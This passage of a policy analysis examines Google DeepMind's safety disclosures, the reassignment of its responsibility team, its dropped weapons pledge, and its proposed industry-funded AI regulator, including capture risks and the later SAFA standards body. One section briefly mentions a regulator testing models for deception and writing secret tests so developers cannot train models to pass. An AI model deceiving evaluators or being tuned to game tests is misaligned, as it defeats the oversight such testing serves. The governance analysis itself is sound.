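Google published documentation for later models more quickly. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, is dated 1 August 2025, the day Google released the model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate report on severe risks the same month. In the report, Google DeepMind described how it looks for ways the model could help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It drew on case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement, and admitted that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain. The public had far less information than this when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

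Google did not initially name the outside testers of Gemini 3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, called their omission from the model's documents disappointing, since known testers could confirm or dispute what Google wrote. In a post on 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers and announced a wider partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, but it didn't describe what each tester had found.

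The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows that more detail is possible. Its entry for one of Google's rivals lists nine outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, and the subjects each examined. It also records that the company gave outsiders at most two to three weeks of access before release.

Reporting on new models was purely voluntary until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model and to state how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use any. Google promises in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in April 2026, to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which still leaves most of the decision to the company. Google now proposes annual audits that would narrow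 that discretion, but only if Congress adopted them.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute also grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators, from published test results to whistleblower policies. A panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade in six areas, and the overall grade is an average. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind got a C, up from a C− that July. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest grade any company received.

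These grades don't support the claim that Google is unusually careless, but they are less useful for judging small differences between companies. The experts judge mostly from public documents and companies' own answers, so a developer that does good work privately can get a lower mark than one that publishes more. The institute also chose the indicators, and it has firm views on how strictly governments should regulate AI.

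### The responsibility team's move

In August 2026 Google decided to move about 90 AI responsibility staff from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that runs its lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises Erin Woo's reporting in the Wall Street Journal, staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a fear that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats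 in new models.

Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. That is plausible, because much of the harm a model can do depends on the product around it. But Google had given nearly the opposite reason two years earlier, when it moved other responsible-AI staff into Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, a 2024 memo to employees, Sundar Pichai wrote that those staff needed "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The same memo described moving some other teams into a central trust and safety group, so Google did not put all this work in one place in 2024 either.

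The obvious worry is a conflict of interest, because the team's findings could strengthen the case for rules that its new colleagues are lobbying against. Managers in global affairs also have more reason than researchers to care how a finding will look in public. The move came weeks after Hassabis gave up running the laboratory. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google DeepMind was losing some of its independence from the rest of the company. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that its mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The staff's fears are so far predictions, and there would be much stronger evidence for them if global affairs delayed or softened a safety report, or if testers lost access to models in development.

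### The weapons pledge

Google openly dropped another promise in February 2025, when it removed the pledge in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with their governments on national security. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees publicly said they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google did not break a promise by signing the deal, because it had withdrawn the pledge more than a year earlier, though people can still object to the deal on moral grounds. The episode is still relevant to lawmakers because Google could withdraw its safety commitments in the same way.

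## Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator and the charge of regulatory capture

In June 2026 Google proposed its own design for an AI regulator. Critics fear the plan would lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

### How capture happens

A regulator can be captured without bribes or bad intentions. If it is funded by fees from the firms it oversees, it has a reason not to anger them, especially if a few firms pay most of those fees. In a technical field, its staff may also have to ask those firms what is dangerous and which tests are feasible, and even honest answers will tend to reflect the firms' interests. Seats on the board give companies votes on the rules. The regulator's employees may treat a company leniently if they hope to work there later, and those who used to work for one may share its assumptions.

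Compliance costs can favour large firms even when the regulator is strict and independent. A month of safety testing is a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. A company can therefore gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more.

In October 2023, well before Google proposed a regulator, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of fearmongering and trying to capture AI regulation. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued at about the same time that large companies were playing up the risk of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments should start discussing the risks of far more capable systems before those systems arrived. Meta also had an interest in the dispute,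 since it released its models openly and stood to lose from limits on doing so. The argument was mostly about motives, which are hard to prove, but Google's 2026 proposal is specific enough to check against the objections.

### What Google proposed

Google calls its proposed regulator a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. One of Google's models is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google also cites state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. These institutions are very different. The medical association, for example, is a voluntary membership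 group that doesn't license doctors.

Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model would be one trained with 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Google thinks this threshold is a poor measure of risk. It wants either the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or the FARO itself to replace the threshold promptly with a test of capabilities, such as whether a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

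The FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't say how many of each. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the FARO. It could pay market salaries to attract experts, and its staff could hold security clearances.

A professional audit firm would check once a year whether each developer had followed its published safety plan. Google calls these audits "procedural" because they wouldn't judge the quality of the plan. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the plan and tested the model properly. Audits of the models themselves could become compulsory later, once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

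Google wants three protections for the companies under audit:

- Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards.
- A company could address the findings, and submit a plan for correcting them, before the auditor finalised the report.
- The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Auditors normally give companies a chance to respond, which gets problems fixed sooner. Secrecy also has a real justification, since a report might describe a weakness that hackers could use. But Google doesn't propose even a public summary, so outsiders couldn't tell a clean audit from a bad one. The limit on documents is more worrying, because an auditor who sees mainly model cards can't easily discover what a company left out of them. Thin documentation was one of the main complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

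Google also hopes other governments will automatically accept any model the FARO verifies, which would make an American body's standards the global benchmark.

It is unclear how much of Google's plan would be compulsory at first. Google says the bodies it uses as models bind their members, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary".

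### What Hassabis's essay adds

Hassabis's July essay proposes a similar body with a bigger role. Its staff would test frontier models directly, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, and would look for signs of deception as well as dangerous skills in hacking or biology. They would at first design the tests in consultation with the companies, but would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough, a power that Google's white paper does not include.

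Companies would voluntarily share their models "up to 30 days before release". That wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company that shared a model the day before launch would technically comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, describes the period as "at least" 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

Hassabis wrote in his essay that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He told Axios that it would have an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The independent majority is his most important concession to critics who fear capture, but it appears in neither his essay nor Google's paper.

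### Conflicts of interest and FINRA's record

Critics of the plan point to FINRA's record as evidence that industry-funded regulators are too lenient. According to Kahn, Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year FINRA had not used its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". Using public records, SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

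Bennett's criticism is the most persuasive because he did the job. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find FINRA lax, and it examined only one of FINRA's powers over one year. Neither Bennett nor SLCG compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same work, and firms can capture government agencies too. The evidence shows that an industry-funded regulator can be too lenient, but it doesn't show that a government agency would be stricter.

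An AI regulator would depend more on each company that funds it than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so few of them can threaten its budget. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that only a handful of models now exceed the 10^26 threshold. If five or six companies paid for the regulator, losing the goodwill of any one of them could put much of its budget at risk.

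The history of financial regulation also shows how much self-regulation depends on the agency supervising it. According to the Cato Institute, Congress expanded the SEC's authority over self-regulators in 1975 after seeing gaps in their performance. The SEC gained more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a similar lesson for AI in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). He accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never the whole of it.

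Google's plan only partly meets this objection. It gives the federal supervisor an "ultimate veto", which can block a bad rule but can't supply one the regulator never wrote. A captured regulator may do most of its harm by failing to act. As Thomas explains, the SEC can add to a self-regulator's rules, whereas the energy regulator can order the grid body to propose a standard but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. Google cites both arrangements as precedents without choosing between them.

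### The missing path to mandatory testing

According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety research group LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, and he asked for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

His first point is right. Hassabis wrote that mandatory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective and robust, but he set no date and didn't say who would decide that they had. If the board decides and companies hold many of its seats, they can delay mandatory testing by continuing to ask for better tests. Google's paper is vaguer still, placing compulsory audits of models in "the longer term". Bengio's request for independent audits is closer to being met, since Google proposes them and Hassabis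 would encourage outside auditors to help with assessments.

Amodei has proposed a different kind of regulator, based on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it opens. A frontier developer can therefore support binding rules without asking for a voluntary phase, although such an agency would probably take longer to set up.

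### Which developers and harms the plan covers

The burden on small developers is a weaker objection to these proposals than it was in the general debate of 2023. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and update the benchmarks as capabilities advance. Google's initial threshold would also exempt almost all developers. As Thomas points out, a company that can pay for computing on that scale can afford to take part in a regulator.

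Open-source developers have more to worry about. Hassabis would apply the tests to both open and closed frontier models. Including open models makes sense for safety, because a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. But a company that gives its model away may have less revenue to pay for compliance, and its closed-model competitors would help write the tests. The new capability threshold could be an even bigger problem. Google would allow the FARO to set it, but Thomas argues that the government supervisor should, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves.

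Gregory Gondwe, a journalism scholar at the University of Alabama, objects that Google's regulator would ignore some kinds of harm. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) argues that Google reserves a new institution for dramatic threats such as cyberattacks and leaves everyday AI largely to existing law. Existing law usually addresses specific acts with identifiable victims. Gondwe gives the example of a local newspaper that loses readers because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting. Together, the summaries can ruin the business even if none of them breaks the law.

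That example matters because Google runs the largest search engine. Its plan would put its newest and most hypothetical risks under a special regulator but leave its main business out. Google does ask for some new law on everyday AI: federal rules to protect children who use chatbots, including a ban on game-like rewards, and a requirement to watermark AI-generated content. It suggests watermarks "like SynthID", which is Google's own technology, so this request could also help the company commercially. A narrow regulator is also reasonable, since experts on biological weapons are unlikely to be experts on newspaper revenue. Gondwe's objection is a stronger argument for additional rules than against a body that tests frontier models.

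Gondwe also asks for a public-interest majority on the board, funding that the law requires and an independent party administers, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies. Google's paper includes none of the four. He worries that countries that had no part in writing the standards would come under pressure to accept them, and that an American security regulator would pay little attention to problems such as models that work badly in local languages.

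### The case for an industry-funded body

Walker presents the plan as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation, and argues that an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight could react quickly without holding back progress. The practical argument for such a body is stronger than this suggests. Thomas puts the annual pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million, which Congress will not offer civil servants. Member fees also protect the budget from annual fights in Congress, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues, and the government can keep the final say over binding rules.

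Government regulators have their own problems with independence. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any federal supervisor to follow the politics of the day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months in the job. A month earlier, the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its best models, with no established procedure for restoring them. These events make a private board whose members the president can't dismiss look more attractive.

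Thomas accepts that industry could capture such a body and proposes safeguards. Independent governors would hold two or three more seats than industry governors, much like on FINRA's board, which has 12 public and 10 industry governors. Member companies would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no firm had its own seat. The supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly if the private body was too lenient.

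This design answers much of the criticism of Google's version, but it still leaves some room for industry influence. Most of the industry governors would have to approve any new independent governor, so companies could reject candidates they expect to be tough. Thomas would also raise the money from firms that supply computing power, to limit the influence of any one AI developer. This would be less effective at limiting Google's influence, because Google is both a leading developer and one of the largest suppliers of computing power.

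Support from rivals counts against the idea that the plan is a trick to benefit Google alone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Kahn reports that Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI partly out of fear that Google would control very powerful AI, thought it a good starting point for discussion. They would have noticed an obvious advantage for Google. But they all run large companies, so the plan could still favor incumbents as a group. Thomas had also proposed a supervised self-regulator for AI in April, two months before the white paper, so the idea didn't originate with Google.

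### What became of the plan

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials before he published his essay. Within days, news emerged that the government was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to lobby for his version.

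The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it. Wall Street firms also wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and the proposal would have given them a role in setting the standards. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also named Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter of the idea.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of later reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Google's support and its rivals' praise had not been enough to get the order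 signed, which suggests that Google's influence in Washington has limits.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its standards would cover pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers remained undefined.

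SAFA would be much easier to capture than the body Google originally proposed. According to an earlier Lawfare article, a supervised self-regulator differs from voluntary self-regulation in having statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. SAFA would begin without government oversight, and three companies can't give themselves statutory authority or force a competitor to join. 李 reports that the organisers didn't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be part of the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry feared SAFA would shut open-source developers out of writing the standards. SAFA could still do some good. The working group was considering respected outsiders as scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, founder of the independent evaluator METR, and common incident-reporting rules would be useful even without penalties.

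### Blocking rules and writing them

Critics now accuse Google both of blocking regulation and of trying to write it. Both charges can be true, because a company that wants to keep control of its products has reason to resist rules others enforce and to propose rules it would help administer. Google's opposition to SB 1047 and its later proposal for a body with industry board members fit that pattern. Its decision to sign the EU's Code of Practice fits less well, because public authorities enforce the AI Act and Google has no seat on them.

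Critics who call it obstruction when Google opposes a rule and capture when it supports one should say what the company could do to satisfy them, because otherwise nothing it does could count in its favour. A fairer test is whether Google will support provisions that reduce its own control, such as a legal guarantee of an independent majority, a supervisor that can write rules itself, public audit summaries and a date for compulsory testing. Hassabis has endorsed an independent majority and compulsory testing, though without a date for the testing. Google's white paper commits the company to neither. SAFA will make the company's intentions easier to judge, because once it exists Google can either keep asking Congress for a supervised regulator or argue that the industry already has one.
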